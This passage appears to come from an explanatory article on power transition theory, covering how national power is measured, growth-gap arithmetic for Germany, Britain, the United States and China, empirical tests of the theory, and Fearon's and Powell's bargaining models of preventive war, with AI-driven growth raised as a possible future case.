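# Power transitions and how rivals respond to a fast-growing economic leader

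## Relative power and the arithmetic of growth gaps

A power transition is a shift in relative power between large states that changes, or threatens to change, which of them ranks first. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out the first theory of such shifts in 1958, and later scholars have mostly studied when they end in war. Economic growth usually starts the process. If one economy outgrows another for long enough, its government can pay for more soldiers, ships and laboratories, and its rivals have to decide how to respond.

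The *dominant state* is the most powerful state in the international system at a given time, and a *challenger* is a strong, dissatisfied state that is catching up with it. Most research on power transitions is about this pair, and the standard example is Germany's rise against Britain before 1914. In these cases, the dominant state's relative power declines as the two countries approach *parity*, or rough equality of power. When a *leader pulls away*, a state that is already ahead grows faster than everyone else, so its rivals' relative power declines instead. The rivals move further from parity with the leader, which will likely end up with *preponderance*, a large advantage over all of them.

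This changes who has a reason to act and what they can do. A dominant state that fears a challenger is still the strongest state and can act alone. Countries falling behind a leader are already weaker than it is, and many of their options work only if several of them act together. Findings about challengers may therefore not apply to leaders that are pulling away. The question has become more pressing because artificial intelligence (AI) might speed up growth in one country well before the others, and that country could be the current leader.

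Rivals of a fast-growing state can ally against it (*external balancing*) or build up their own economies, technology and forces (*internal balancing*). Internal balancing is cheaper if *technological diffusion*, the spread of the leader's technology through trade, copying, hiring or theft, spares them the work of invention. A rival can also leave resistance to the others, which is called *buck-passing*. *Economic containment* means using trade, finance and technology restrictions to slow the fast-growing state's growth. A *preventive attack* is made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers an attack thought imminent. The reasoning behind preventive attack rests on a *commitment problem*, which is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so its rivals have little reason to trust its promises today. Finally, rivals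 can accept the other state's lead and try to get good terms under it. All of these responses take time, some much more than others, so the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size.

### Measuring power

Power in this field means, roughly, a state's potential to get the outcomes it wants from the international system. Researchers can't measure that potential directly, so they measure resources. The two most popular measures in quantitative work are the size of the economy and the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), according to a codebook from the Korbel School at the University of Denver.

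The index is part of Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set that covers the world's states from 1816 to 2022. It has six components. Two count people (the whole population, and city dwellers alone), two measure industry (iron and steel output, and energy use), and two measure armed force (the number of troops, and military spending). For each component and each year, the compilers add up the values of all states and convert each state's value into a share of the total. The score is the plain average of the six shares:

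CINC = (total population share + urban population share + iron and steel share + energy share + military personnel share + military expenditure share) / 6

A state with a score of 1 would have all of the world's people, steel, energy use and armed force. The highest score so far is that of the United States in 1945, according to the documentation of peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a software tool for loading the data.

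A typing error in an old version of the Correlates of War data shows how much one component can affect a country's averaged score. Russia's military personnel for 2000 were listed as 15,200 (in thousands) instead of 1,004. When Correlates of War corrected the error, Russia's overall score dropped from 0.11 to 0.05.

The equal weights are hard to defend. City dwellers count twice, in both the total and urban populations, so a large, poor country scores high. The index omits income per head, finance, technical skill and nuclear weapons. Steel and energy were decent proxies for industrial strength in 1900, but they are worse ones for an economy based on software and semiconductors. The compilers warn that data quality varies greatly between states and years, and that oddities in each indicator limit comparison over time. Older accounts of power were much broader. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of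 the realist school in international relations, listed nine components, which the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* sets out. The index leaves out several of them, including geography, national character, morale, and the quality of a country's diplomacy and government.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year, reflects its wealth and at least some of the technology behind it. It doesn't measure how much of that wealth a government can turn into power, or how much it has chosen to. In 1870 the United States already produced about as much as Britain, but with its small army and navy it was hardly Britain's equal in world politics. GDP comparisons also depend on which prices are used. One method converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The other, purchasing power parity (PPP), adjusts for the lower price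 of things like haircuts and houses in poor countries. CSIS's *Unpacking China’s GDP*, a data page from a Washington think tank, recommends market rates for comparing countries' international economic power and PPP for judging activity inside a country. That seems sensible, but market rates probably understate what a poorer country's military budget buys, because its government pays soldiers and many weapons makers in local money.

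The choice between market exchange rates and PPP determines which economy counts as larger. Dividing national figures for 2024 by the world totals in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives the United States about 26% of world output at market rates and China about 17%. At PPP, the American share falls to about 15%, while China's, by CSIS's figure, is about 19%. By that measure, China overtook the United States some time ago. CSIS also points out that Chinese officials have often padded the country's figures for political reasons, which affects both measures.

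### How fast a ratio changes

Suppose one economy grows at a yearly rate g1 and another at g2. Each year the ratio of the first to the second changes by a factor of (1 + g1) / (1 + g2), and after t years by that factor to the power t. To find how long the ratio takes to change by a factor k, set the result equal to k and take logarithms:

t = ln(k) / (ln(1 + g1) − ln(1 + g2))

With k = 2, this formula gives the *relative doubling time*, the number of years one economy takes to double in size relative to another. The denominator is the *growth gap*, the difference between the two yearly growth rates, in logarithmic form. For rates of a few percent, this is very close to subtracting one rate from the other, so the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the gap in percentage points. An economy growing at 5% doubles in size relative to one growing at 2% in about 24 years. With rates of 8% and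 5%, it takes nearly 25 years, because the doubling time depends almost entirely on the gap and very little on how fast both economies are growing.

Jacek Kugler and Organski compiled a table of each great power's share of the group's total output. Dividing one country's share by another's gives the ratio of their outputs, since the total cancels out. The ratio of Germany's output to Britain's rose from 16.8/19.3, or 0.87, in 1870 to 17.0/14.3, or 1.19, in 1913, an increase by a factor of 1.37. The natural logarithm of that factor, before rounding, is about 0.312, and dividing it by 43 years gives a growth gap of roughly 0.7% a year. Dividing ln(2) by the unrounded gap shows that the ratio would take 96 years to double at that rate. The same steps give the American figures.

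| Country | Share in 1870 | Share in 1913 | Growth gap over Britain | Relative doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.6% | 36.0% | 2.1% a year | 33 years |
| Germany | 16.8% | 17.0% | 0.7% a year | 96 years |
| Britain | 19.3% | 14.3% | | |

Germany's lead over Britain looks surprisingly small for such a well-known shift. Germany's share of great-power output barely changed in four decades, while Britain's fell by five points. The country that gained was the United States, whose economy grew from the same size as Britain's to two and a half times as large. Measured by output alone, the American shift was the bigger one. It also more closely resembles a leader pulling away, because the American and British economies started level.

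The formula also shows how long two countries stay close in size. If Germany's growth gap over Britain had been constant, the German economy would have drawn level around 1889. Neither country was ever more than about a fifth larger than the other between 1870 and 1913. At a constant gap, the United States would have been a quarter larger than Britain by about 1880. Power transition theorists think war is most likely at parity, so the size of the growth gap matters to their argument. A narrow gap keeps a challenger and a dominant state near parity for a generation or more, while a wide one takes them through it quickly.

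These are averages between two end points. Actual growth came in booms and slumps, and a statesman in 1895 could not have known what the trend to 1913 would be.

### China and the United States since 1980

China has risen much faster than Germany did. At market exchange rates, its economy was worth $191 billion in 1980 and $18.7 trillion in 2024, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for China* (2025), a copy of the World Bank's series. American output grew from $2.86 trillion to $29.4 trillion over the same years, according to EconDash's *GDP PPP (IMF)* (2026). (The American figure is the same at market exchange rates, because PPP accounting uses American prices as its benchmark.) China's economy therefore grew from about 7% of the size of America's to 64%, which implies a growth gap of 5.1% a year and a relative doubling time of between 13 and 14 years.

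The result is sensitive to the starting figure. The IMF and the World Bank nearly agree about China's output in 2024, but the IMF's figure for 1980 is $307 billion, about 60% higher than the World Bank's. Starting from the IMF figure reduces the growth gap to 4.1% a year and raises the doubling time to 17 years. Inflation-adjusted growth rates provide a check that does not depend on the exchange rate. According to CSIS, China has grown by an average of almost 9% a year since 1990, compared with roughly 2.5% for the United States, which implies a doubling time of about 11 years. These estimates are approximate, but the doubling times all fall between one and two decades, and all imply that China's rise was several times faster than Germany's.

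Whether China has caught up with the United States depends on the measure. DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* gives the World Bank's PPP figures for 2025 as $41.2 trillion for China and $30.8 trillion for the United States, which makes the Chinese economy a third larger. At market exchange rates, IMF figures put Chinese output at about 70% of American output in 2020 and 64% in 2025. On that measure the United States was pulling away again, by almost 2% a year, although the IMF projects that the ratio will partially recover to 66% in 2026. CSIS reports official Chinese growth of about 5% in both 2023 and 2024, faster than American growth, so the fall in the ratio must come from prices and the exchange rate. The measure a government watches could affect whether it sees itself as rising or declining.

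Small changes in the growth gap also shift the date of any overtaking by many years. Starting from 64% of the American economy at market rates, China would reach parity in about nine years if the gap returned to its post-1980 average of 5.1%. At the growth rates of 2020 to 2025, it would never reach parity. With a 5.1% gap, China would also go from 80% to 125% of the size of the American economy in under nine years, compared with more than sixty years at the German pace.

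Even so, the fastest of these shifts gave other governments a decade or more between doublings in relative size. Some forecasts of AI allow for a leader growing at 30% a year. If its rivals grew at 2%, its relative size would double in less than three years. Organski and most of his successors based their work on the European great powers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, whose ranking took decades to change.

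## Power transition theory and its first tests

In his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, Organski argued that great wars happen when two rivals are about equally strong, and that a clear leader keeps the peace. Most of his colleagues believed nearly the opposite, that peace depended on a balance of power in which no state or alliance was strong enough to defeat the rest.

### Organski's argument

Organski started from the idea that states are unequal and form a pyramid. Chadwick (2002) describes its layers in a summary of Ronald Tammen and colleagues' restatement of the theory. The dominant state is at the top. Below it are the great powers, which are its potential rivals but also help run the system, then the middle powers, which matter in their own regions, and then all other states. In Organski's view, the dominant state and its friends wrote most of the system's rules and benefit from them.

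Countries change rank because of what happens inside them. Power in this theory comes from population, productivity and political capacity, which is a government's ability to control its country's resources. Population changes slowest and political capacity fastest, according to Chadwick. Organski thought industrialization caused most of the big shifts. Britain industrialized first and for a while had far more power than expected for its population. Countries with more people caught up when they industrialized too, and Britain could do little from outside to stop them.

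Organski limited the theory to this period of uneven industrialization. Before industrialization, rulers gained power mainly through conquest and alliances. Once every country had industrialized, he expected large, sudden shifts in power to become rare again, and he thought scholars would then need a new theory. If AI raised growth in some countries well before others, it might bring back the conditions the theory was meant to cover.

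In this account, growth leads to war only if the rising state is also dissatisfied. States that became powerful after others had set the rules tend to benefit less from those rules, and some want to replace them. A satisfied state can become the most powerful without a war because it wants to keep most of the existing order. Organski forecast China's rise in the same book, but Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that he was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States.

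The danger of war comes when a dissatisfied challenger reaches parity with the dominant state. A much weaker challenger would lose a war, so it puts up with the existing order. At parity it has a real chance of winning, and the dominant state is still strong enough to refuse its demands. An essay on E-IR, an international relations website, calls parity the prerequisite of war and dissatisfaction its determinant. Greve and Levy attribute to the theory the strong claim that parity is necessary for war whenever power is shifting. That claim is easy to test, since a single war between clearly unequal states during a power shift would count against it.

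Balance-of-power theorists agree with Organski that neither side can be sure of winning at parity, but they disagree with him about how governments react to that uncertainty. They think it makes governments cautious, and that the danger is a state so strong that it can attack at little risk. Organski answered that such a state has little to fight for, because it already has the rules it wants and is too strong for weaker states to dare attack it. He expected the weaker side to be the aggressor.

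Power transition theorists also disagree with balance-of-power theorists about whether states change partners freely to offset whoever is growing too strong. They expect alliances to follow satisfaction with the international order, so a government that is content with it won't abandon a friend just because the friend is growing. If power transition theorists are right, external balancing against a well-liked leader will be rare.

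### The War Ledger and a retest

Twenty-two years later, Organski and Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* on pairs of the strongest states, using total output to measure power. Their later retrospective tabulates 20 cases. There was no major war in the four cases of preponderance or the six cases of parity without overtaking, but there were five wars in the ten cases where one state overtook the other. In their data, neither parity nor overtaking was sufficient for war.

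The 20 cases are not independent. Each world war set Germany against several of the strongest states at once, and a test of pairs counts each of those fights as a separate war. The five wars in the test probably come from the two world wars and at most one or two others. If the 20 cases were independent, chance would put all five wars among the ten overtakings less than 2% of the time. With three independent wars, the same rough calculation gives about 11%, and with two it gives 24%.

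Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, covered a longer period, from 1816 to 1975, and divided it into eight parts of roughly 20 years each. They used a composite index of capabilities and called a pair unequal if the two states' shares differed by 20% or more in any year. They also counted every war with a major power on each side, whereas Organski and Kugler had counted only the largest. The table gives the number of pairs that fought.

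| Pair of states | Organski and Kugler, strongest states | Houweling and Siccama, strongest states | Houweling and Siccama, all major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 of 4 | 2 of 12 | 17 of 75 |
| Roughly equal, no overtaking | 0 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 18 |
| One overtakes the other | 5 of 10 | 8 of 17 | 12 of 26 |

Overtaking also looks dangerous among all major powers. Of the pairs in which one state overtook the other, 46% fought, compared with 23% of the other pairs. But here unequal pairs fought too, about as often as equal pairs without an overtaking, so parity on its own made no difference.

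The 11 warring pairs among the strongest states also come from only five wars, judging by the dates and participants that Houweling and Siccama list: the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, the two world wars and the Korean War. Few people would attribute the Korean War to China overtaking another state, and its inclusion depends on a coding rule. A state that joined the major powers counted as having overtaken every member with a lower score, and China joined in 1950.

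Houweling and Siccama also looked at states one at a time. In 14 of the 20 cases where a top-ranking state was involved in a transition, it fought a war with another top-ranking state in the same period, compared with 2 of the 8 cases without a transition. They explained the six exceptions by arguing that France and Russia were allies after 1815, that nuclear weapons deterred the United States, the Soviet Union and China after 1966, and that Russia in the 1860s had just finished a war and faced unrest at home. These explanations are reasonable, but Houweling and Siccama came up with them after they knew the outcomes. The nuclear explanation matters most today because it suggests that the older cases may overstate the risk of war between nuclear powers.

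### Whether war comes before or after the overtaking

In 1958 Organski predicted that a challenger would attack before catching up with the dominant state. He and Kugler later found that challengers had fought after overtaking it. That timing is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a challenger that is already ahead and still growing faster could get better terms by waiting. William Thompson repeated the test with a different measure of power and found that war came before the challenger overtook the dominant state.

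Part of the disagreement probably comes from different measures of power. Thompson and George Modelski later compiled figures on warships going back to the 1490s. According to Houweling and Siccama, Thompson also found that Britain and the United States rose economically before they rose at sea, and that naval decline lagged behind economic decline. A challenger could therefore pass the dominant state in output well before it did so in ships. Germany's economy was larger than Britain's by 1913, but its navy was still smaller in 1914. The First World War therefore came after the overtaking if power is measured by output, although Germany never overtook Britain in naval strength.

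Houweling and Siccama's retest can't settle whether overtakings lead to war, because it matched any war with any overtaking in the same 20-year period, whichever happened first. They admitted that the design was primitive in this respect.

DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assessed power transition research as a whole by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who asked whether changes to a theory produce new testable predictions or only protect it from its failures. They judged the work progressive on the whole and praised Douglas Lemke's extension of the theory to regional hierarchies, each with its own dominant state. But they saw signs of degeneration in how the theory's followers handled the timing of wars, who starts them, and what causes them.

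If war comes before the challenger overtakes the dominant state, the declining dominant state has a motive to start it, perhaps a better one than the challenger has. Organski's argument doesn't explain why the two sides fail to strike a bargain that reflects their new strengths. Later bargaining models of war start from that question.

### Recovery after defeat

A dominant state that defeats its challenger may not stay ahead for long. In *The Costs of Major Wars*, Organski and Kugler (1977) followed winners, losers and neutrals after major wars in 32 cases. War made little lasting difference to the power of winners and neutrals. Losers fell well behind at first but returned to their old growth path within 15 to 20 years. They called this recovery the phoenix factor.

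Such a recovery requires very fast growth. A country that ends a war 30% below its old growth path must beat its old growth rate by about two percentage points a year for 18 years to return to that path. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013), a study of the most severe international and civil wars since 1920, found that all belligerents made up their population losses, but that economic results differed, with the most developed countries making this kind of rapid recovery.

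The finding weakens the case for preventive attack, since even a complete victory over an advanced rival would delay it by less than two decades. But West Germany and Japan, the best-known examples of such a recovery, recovered as American allies with American troops on their soil, so they regained large economies without becoming enemies of the United States again. The value of a delay also depends on how fast the contest moves. Fifteen years was not very long in the rivalry between Britain and Germany, but it would be more than enough if AI let a state build a decisive lead in two or three years.

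### The peaceful American transition

The United States overtook Britain without a war. Power transition theorists usually explain this by saying that Americans were satisfied with the order Britain led and shared a language, a tradition of representative government and a great deal of trade with Britain. Germany wanted colonies and a fleet to match its industry. *Power Transition Theory*, a sceptical essay reposted on an Indian defence forum, traces much of the theory's appeal to the contrast between these two cases.

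The American record in the 1890s was less friendly than this suggests. The United States kept high tariffs while Britain practised free trade. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland's government demanded that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and people on both sides of the Atlantic talked of war. Three years later, the United States took most of Spain's remaining colonies, and it was building one of the world's largest navies. An observer in 1896 could easily have classified the United States as the dissatisfied power.

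Britain made concessions to the United States. It accepted arbitration over Venezuela, in 1901 gave up its treaty right to a share in any canal across Central America, and then withdrew most of its warships from the region. These concessions may be why Americans were satisfied, in which case their satisfaction was partly a result of British policy and not an independent cause of peace. Germany was also building a fleet across the North Sea, which gave Britain a more pressing reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States.

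The timing is another difficulty. The American and British economies were about the same size in 1870, and the dispute closest to that date, over damage by British-built Confederate warships, ended in arbitration in 1872. At the average growth gap of 2.1% a year, the American economy would have been about 70% larger than Britain's by 1895. If parity is the dangerous point, the two countries had passed it before the Venezuelan crisis. Satisfaction, British concessions and a gap that was already too wide could each explain the peace, and one case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

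### Measuring dissatisfaction

If a researcher calls Germany dissatisfied because it went to war and the United States satisfied because it didn't, the theory can't be proved wrong. An independent measure of satisfaction must be one the researcher could have worked out before knowing whether war would break out.

Two such measures became common. Woosang Kim compared the challenger's allies with those of the dominant state, assuming that states with similar alliances want similar things. Suzanne Werner, working with Kugler and with Lemke, used military build-ups instead, reasoning that a challenger that raises its military spending unusually fast is probably preparing to change the order by force.

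Both measures are independent of the outbreak of war in the narrow sense, but neither is a very good guide to motives. The United States had no peacetime alliances before 1914, so comparing alliance lists is little help in judging what Americans thought of British leadership. A military build-up may come from fear rather than ambition, and governments that expect a war for any reason will arm for it, so this measure may reflect the approach of war as much as its cause. It also fits badly with the standard account of the American case, because the US Navy was growing fast. Direct evidence of motives was scarce too. In 1992, Houweling and Siccama knew of no study of what states had said about their own position during a transition.

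In his 2020 book *Thucydides's Trap?*, Steve Chan, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, made dissatisfaction a main target of criticism. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) sets out his case and the replies to it. Chan rejects the assumption that rising states want to overturn the international order while established ones defend it. He finds the evidence that China wants to overturn it inconclusive, and thinks the United States under Donald Trump was the more revisionist of the two. He also thinks the lines between status quo and revisionist states, and between parity and dominance, are arbitrary. And he worries that the theory could help cause the wars it predicts if officials who believe it treat every rising state as a threat.

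Tadeusz Kugler and J. Patrick Rhamey replied that Chan had overlooked much of the recent research, including work on measuring political capacity. Kugler also objected that Chan had lumped the theory together with Graham Allison's popular "Thucydides's Trap", a looser argument about rising and ruling powers. These complaints are fair, but they don't address the point about dissatisfaction. DiCicco and colleagues note that even Rhamey conceded that researchers had not fully resolved how to measure dissatisfaction. Another reviewer, Yuan-kang Wang, found Chan's criticism of power transition theory more convincing than his criticism of Allison.

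The problem is serious because the theory relies on dissatisfaction to explain which overtakings lead to major war, and half of those in Organski and Kugler's own table passed without one. Without a reliable measure of dissatisfaction, the statistical record supports only the weaker claim that overtakings among great powers have been more dangerous than other times.

### What the theory implies for a leader pulling away

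By Organski's reasoning, a leader that pulls away makes a great war less likely. Once it is far stronger than its rivals, none of them can hope to defeat it, and it has no need to fight for rules it already likes. This is plausible once the gap is wide, but much less so while the gap is still opening.

A challenger that is catching up gains by waiting, but a rival that is falling behind has the most reason to fight early, if it is ever going to fight. Suppose a rival's economy is 64% the size of the leader's, as China's was compared with that of the United States at market exchange rates in 2025. If the leader then grew at 30% a year and the rival at 2%, the rival would fall below a third of the leader's size in under three years. Its government would know that it was unlikely to get a better chance, and the leader could not make a binding promise to be generous later. So although a wide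 gap may well bring peace, a rival that expects one could start a war before the gap opens.

Organski compared single states, so his theory treats a leader as preponderant if it is much stronger than each rival, even if several rivals together could match it. At market exchange rates, the United States produces more than any other country but far less than all the others combined. If its lead grew, its output would reach parity with, and then exceed, that of one possible coalition after another. The theory implies that each of these shifts could be dangerous if the rivals combined and were dissatisfied.

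Other countries might become dissatisfied because of the leader's growth. Organski treated the dominant state as content with the international order, but a leader that is growing stronger quickly can demand better terms on trade, technology or territory. Countries that accepted its position under the old rules may not accept the new ones. Chan's objection to the idea that established powers always defend the status quo is especially relevant here.

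The early tests offer little help because none of them separates widening gaps from narrowing ones. Organski and Kugler had only four cases of preponderance. Houweling and Siccama had 75 unequal pairs, but they counted a difference of 20% as unequal, far short of preponderance. Seventeen of those pairs fought, though some were probably drawn into world wars that other states had started. Still, that is nearly a quarter of the unequal pairs, so a moderate lead has not been much protection against war.

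## Why a declining state might attack first

A preventive attack looks like a mistake for both sides, because war destroys things they could have divided between them. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 in the fighting, whichever side won. War is then worth 40 to each side on average, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that such bargains exist under very broad conditions. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two governments couldn't agree on something better, as well as why one of them expected to gain from fighting.

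Fearon gave two main reasons why governments may fail to agree. One is that each has secrets about its own strength and reasons to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, which arises because no court or police force can hold a rising state to today's terms once it could get better ones by threatening war. Fearon also considered prizes that two states can't divide, although he thought they were rare. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that even then the two sides could draw lots, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, which is again a commitment problem.

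In this account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. This can happen when the two governments agree exactly about how power is shifting and neither is especially greedy. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq a great deal of influence over the United States, which depended on oil.

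The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting later rather than making concessions, its rival would gain nothing by growing stronger, and the declining state would have no reason to attack now. But both sides know that once the rival is stronger, the declining state will prefer to concede.

### The condition for an attack

In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize worth 1 every round, forever. Each round the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war gets the whole prize in that round and every later one. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 in the first round and p2 in any later round. The discount factor, d, is the value today of 1 that arrives next round. The stream of prizes is therefore worth 1/(1 − d), which is 10 when d = 0.9. War reduces the declining state's payoff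 by c, once.

An attack in the first round is worth this much to the declining state:

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c

From the second round on, the rising state will demand as much as it can get without a war. That leaves its rival with only what a war would be worth by then, which is (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c. In the first round, the most the rising state can do to prevent an attack is to give up the entire prize. Accepting is therefore worth at most:

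1 + d × [(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c]

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition for war:

d·p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)²

The formula applies as long as a later war would be worth at least zero to the declining state. If it would be worth less, the state gives up everything without a fight and gets nothing from the second round on. With d = 0.9 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 0.01. Three cases show how the condition works.

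| Rising state's chance of winning | d·p2 − p1 | Value of attacking | Most that accepting can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.31 | 4 | 1 | War |
| From 0.5 to 0.55 | −0.005 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| From 0.9 to 0.99 | −0.009 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

In the first case, both states would do better under a binding promise to give the declining state 45% of the prize in every round. The promise would be worth 4.5 to the declining state and 5.5 to the rising one, whereas war gives the declining state 4 and the rising state at most 5. But the rising state will be able to take the entire prize from the second round on, so the declining state would not believe the promise. In the second case, one generous round is enough to compensate the declining state for slightly worse terms afterwards. In the third, the declining state would probably lose a war today, so it has little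 reason to start one.

The cost of war has little effect in this formula. The rising state leaves the declining state only what the declining state could get by fighting, so the declining state loses as much as a war would cost it even if it never fights. If it attacks now, it only takes that loss one round earlier.

War requires a larger shift in power in Powell's version than in Fearon's. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war, and fighting permanently destroys a fixed share of the prize. If that share is a tenth, war occurs only when d·p2 − p1 exceeds about 0.11, compared with 0.01 in Fearon's version. If the two states start with equal chances of winning, the rising state's chance must reach about 0.68 to cause a war, instead of 0.57. Most of the difference comes from who makes the offers. The three cases in the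 table turn out the same way in both versions.

Powell's general result is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one round than the surplus from peace. The surplus is what remains of the prize after each side gets as much as it could secure by fighting. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of more than 11 percentage points causes war between very patient states. The threshold rises to 43 points if war destroys 30%, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough to cause war.

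### Parity and preponderance

The formula implies that a rising state that starts out weak can provoke an attack with a smaller gain than one that starts at parity, so the three cases don't show that only large shifts near parity are dangerous. In Fearon's version, a rising state that starts with a 50% chance of winning has to gain about 7 points to provoke an attack. For one that starts at 20%, a gain of less than 4 is enough, because a weak state has little to offer in return for being left alone when its rival can already get most of the prize. Powell's version requires larger shifts, about 18 points from an even start and 15 from a start of 20%, but the weaker state still needs the smaller gain.

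In both versions, the declining state won't attack if the rising state is already far ahead. With Fearon's numbers, once the rising state's chance of winning reaches 80%, no further shift, however large, would provoke an attack. So parity has no special significance in the bargaining model, unlike in Organski's theory, and large shifts are dangerous at any point before the rising state has a commanding lead.

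The rising state in the model can be a challenger or a leader pulling away. A leader's rivals start out less likely to win a war, so they have less to gain from one than a dominant state facing a challenger, and fewer years in which war is worth considering. Levy, in *Preventive War*, notes that weaker states rarely attack stronger ones whose advantage is growing, though he treats Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. A leader is therefore safer from attack than a challenger, but it isn't fully protected until its lead is large.

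### The length of a round

A round is the time before the two sides can renegotiate their terms. Governments can't rewrite treaties, borders and trade rules every week. If power shifts only slightly between settlements, the declining state can accept slightly worse terms each time. When the rising state grows faster, power shifts more in each round, and a single settlement has to make up for the whole shift.

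Suppose a round lasts two years, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined output. The table shows how much those chances would change over one round if the two economies started at the same size.

| Growth gap | Rising state's chance of winning after one round |
|---|---|
| Germany over Britain, 1870–1913 | 0.504 |
| China over the United States, 1980–2024 | 0.526 |
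| 30% growth against 2% | 0.619 |

Only the last of these exceeds Fearon's threshold of 0.57, and it is still below Powell's 0.68. The calculation is crude because armed forces usually lag behind output. A new weapon can also change the odds suddenly, even when growth rates barely change. Levy thinks limited shifts are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross a military threshold, especially the nuclear one. His examples include Israel's air strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007.

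Levy gives two further reasons why the speed of a rival's rise might matter, neither of which is in the model. A government that doesn't know how far its rival will rise may treat a fast rise as a sign of a large one. A fast rise also leaves a government less time to find allies, rearm or reach an accommodation, so force may look like the only option left.

### Slow shifts and peaceful declines

More frequent negotiations help by making the shift in power within each round smaller, but only up to a point. The political scientist Colin Krainin has shown that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist, because a government can look further ahead than the next round.

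An example based on Powell's assumptions illustrates this. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war destroys a tenth of it, and the declining state is very patient, with d = 0.99. If its rival's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and stops there, attacking is worth 45 to the declining state and peace can be worth as much as 51. If the chance instead keeps rising by 0.05 each round until it reaches 0.9, attacking is still worth 45, but peace is worth at most about 25. The eight steps together cause a war, although no single step would. With d = 0.9 they would not, because most of the losses would come too late to matter much.

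Whether a declining state attacks therefore depends a lot on how much its government cares about the distant future. Levy points out that politicians must deal with the damage from a war they start now but can leave the damage from waiting to their successors. In Fearon's version, even the jump from 0.5 to 0.9 would not lead to an attack if d were only 0.6. But Levy also cites evidence that people take bigger risks when facing losses, which would make a declining government more willing to gamble. It's hard to say which tendency is stronger.

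In *The Origins of Major War*, the political scientist Copeland argues that decline is the main cause of the largest wars. He rejects the views that dominant states start them because they are strong and that rising states start them to improve their position. His cases include the two world wars and the Cold War. According to Levy, Copeland expects more danger when there are only two great powers. When there are several, a declining state may find allies, and attacking one rival would weaken it against the others.

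Copeland's argument fits the bargaining model better than Organski's does, since the declining side loses by waiting. But states have often declined without attacking. Britain didn't attack the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States didn't use force against the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programmes. Levy says he can't think of a single war for which the preventive motive was sufficient. Fearon doubts that this motive alone produced even the war of 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growth. Relative decline seems to make governments more willing to risk war, usually in combination with a dispute or a misjudgement.

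### Ways out

The rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is weak, so it has good reason to look for a promise its rival can believe. Fearon suggests that the rising state could give away some sources of its new strength. European governments did something like this when a state that gained territory let the others make gains too. Such compensation is harder when the new strength comes from economic growth, because a government can't hand over part of its growth rate. It could share technology, but its companies and army would probably object.

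In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) doubt that compensation can keep the peace when one side is about to acquire a powerful new weapon. A transfer of territory today changes the starting point but doesn't prevent the coming shift in power, so the other side will soon ask for more. If the weapon is important enough, the transfers needed to keep the peace would threaten the survival of the state making them.

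Compensation can also create a new commitment problem if what a state gives up is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon thinks a main reason was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded, starting a war that Fearon thinks both sides would have preferred to avoid.

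The rising state could also borrow. In the first worked case, it will be rich later but can't pay enough now, and a loan could cover the difference. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) adds a bond market to the bargaining model and finds that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. It also finds that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous, perhaps because lenders charge more when the wealth that would repay them might never arrive. But Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when a shift is large, likely and durable. These findings can both be true if a small chance of a huge shift is more dangerous than a good chance of a moderate one, but a shift of any given size is more dangerous when it is more likely.

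The two sides could also agree to limit the disputed capability itself, by capping the number of ships or banning a certain weapon. That only works if each can check what the other is doing, which is hard when a weapons programme is secret. Bas and Coe assume that neither side would keep an agreement that can't be checked.

Finally, an outside power could guarantee the terms by threatening to punish whoever breaks them. Small states can sometimes find such a guarantor. The strongest states have much more difficulty finding one, because no other state is strong enough to punish them, and a leader that is growing faster than the rest becomes harder to punish every year.

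### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American leaders knew that Soviet scientists were working on a bomb. They broadly agreed that a Soviet bomb would remove a large American advantage, make Western Europe harder to defend, and expose the United States itself to a surprise attack. They expected a large shift in power, starting while the United States was ahead, and had little reason to trust Stalin's promises.

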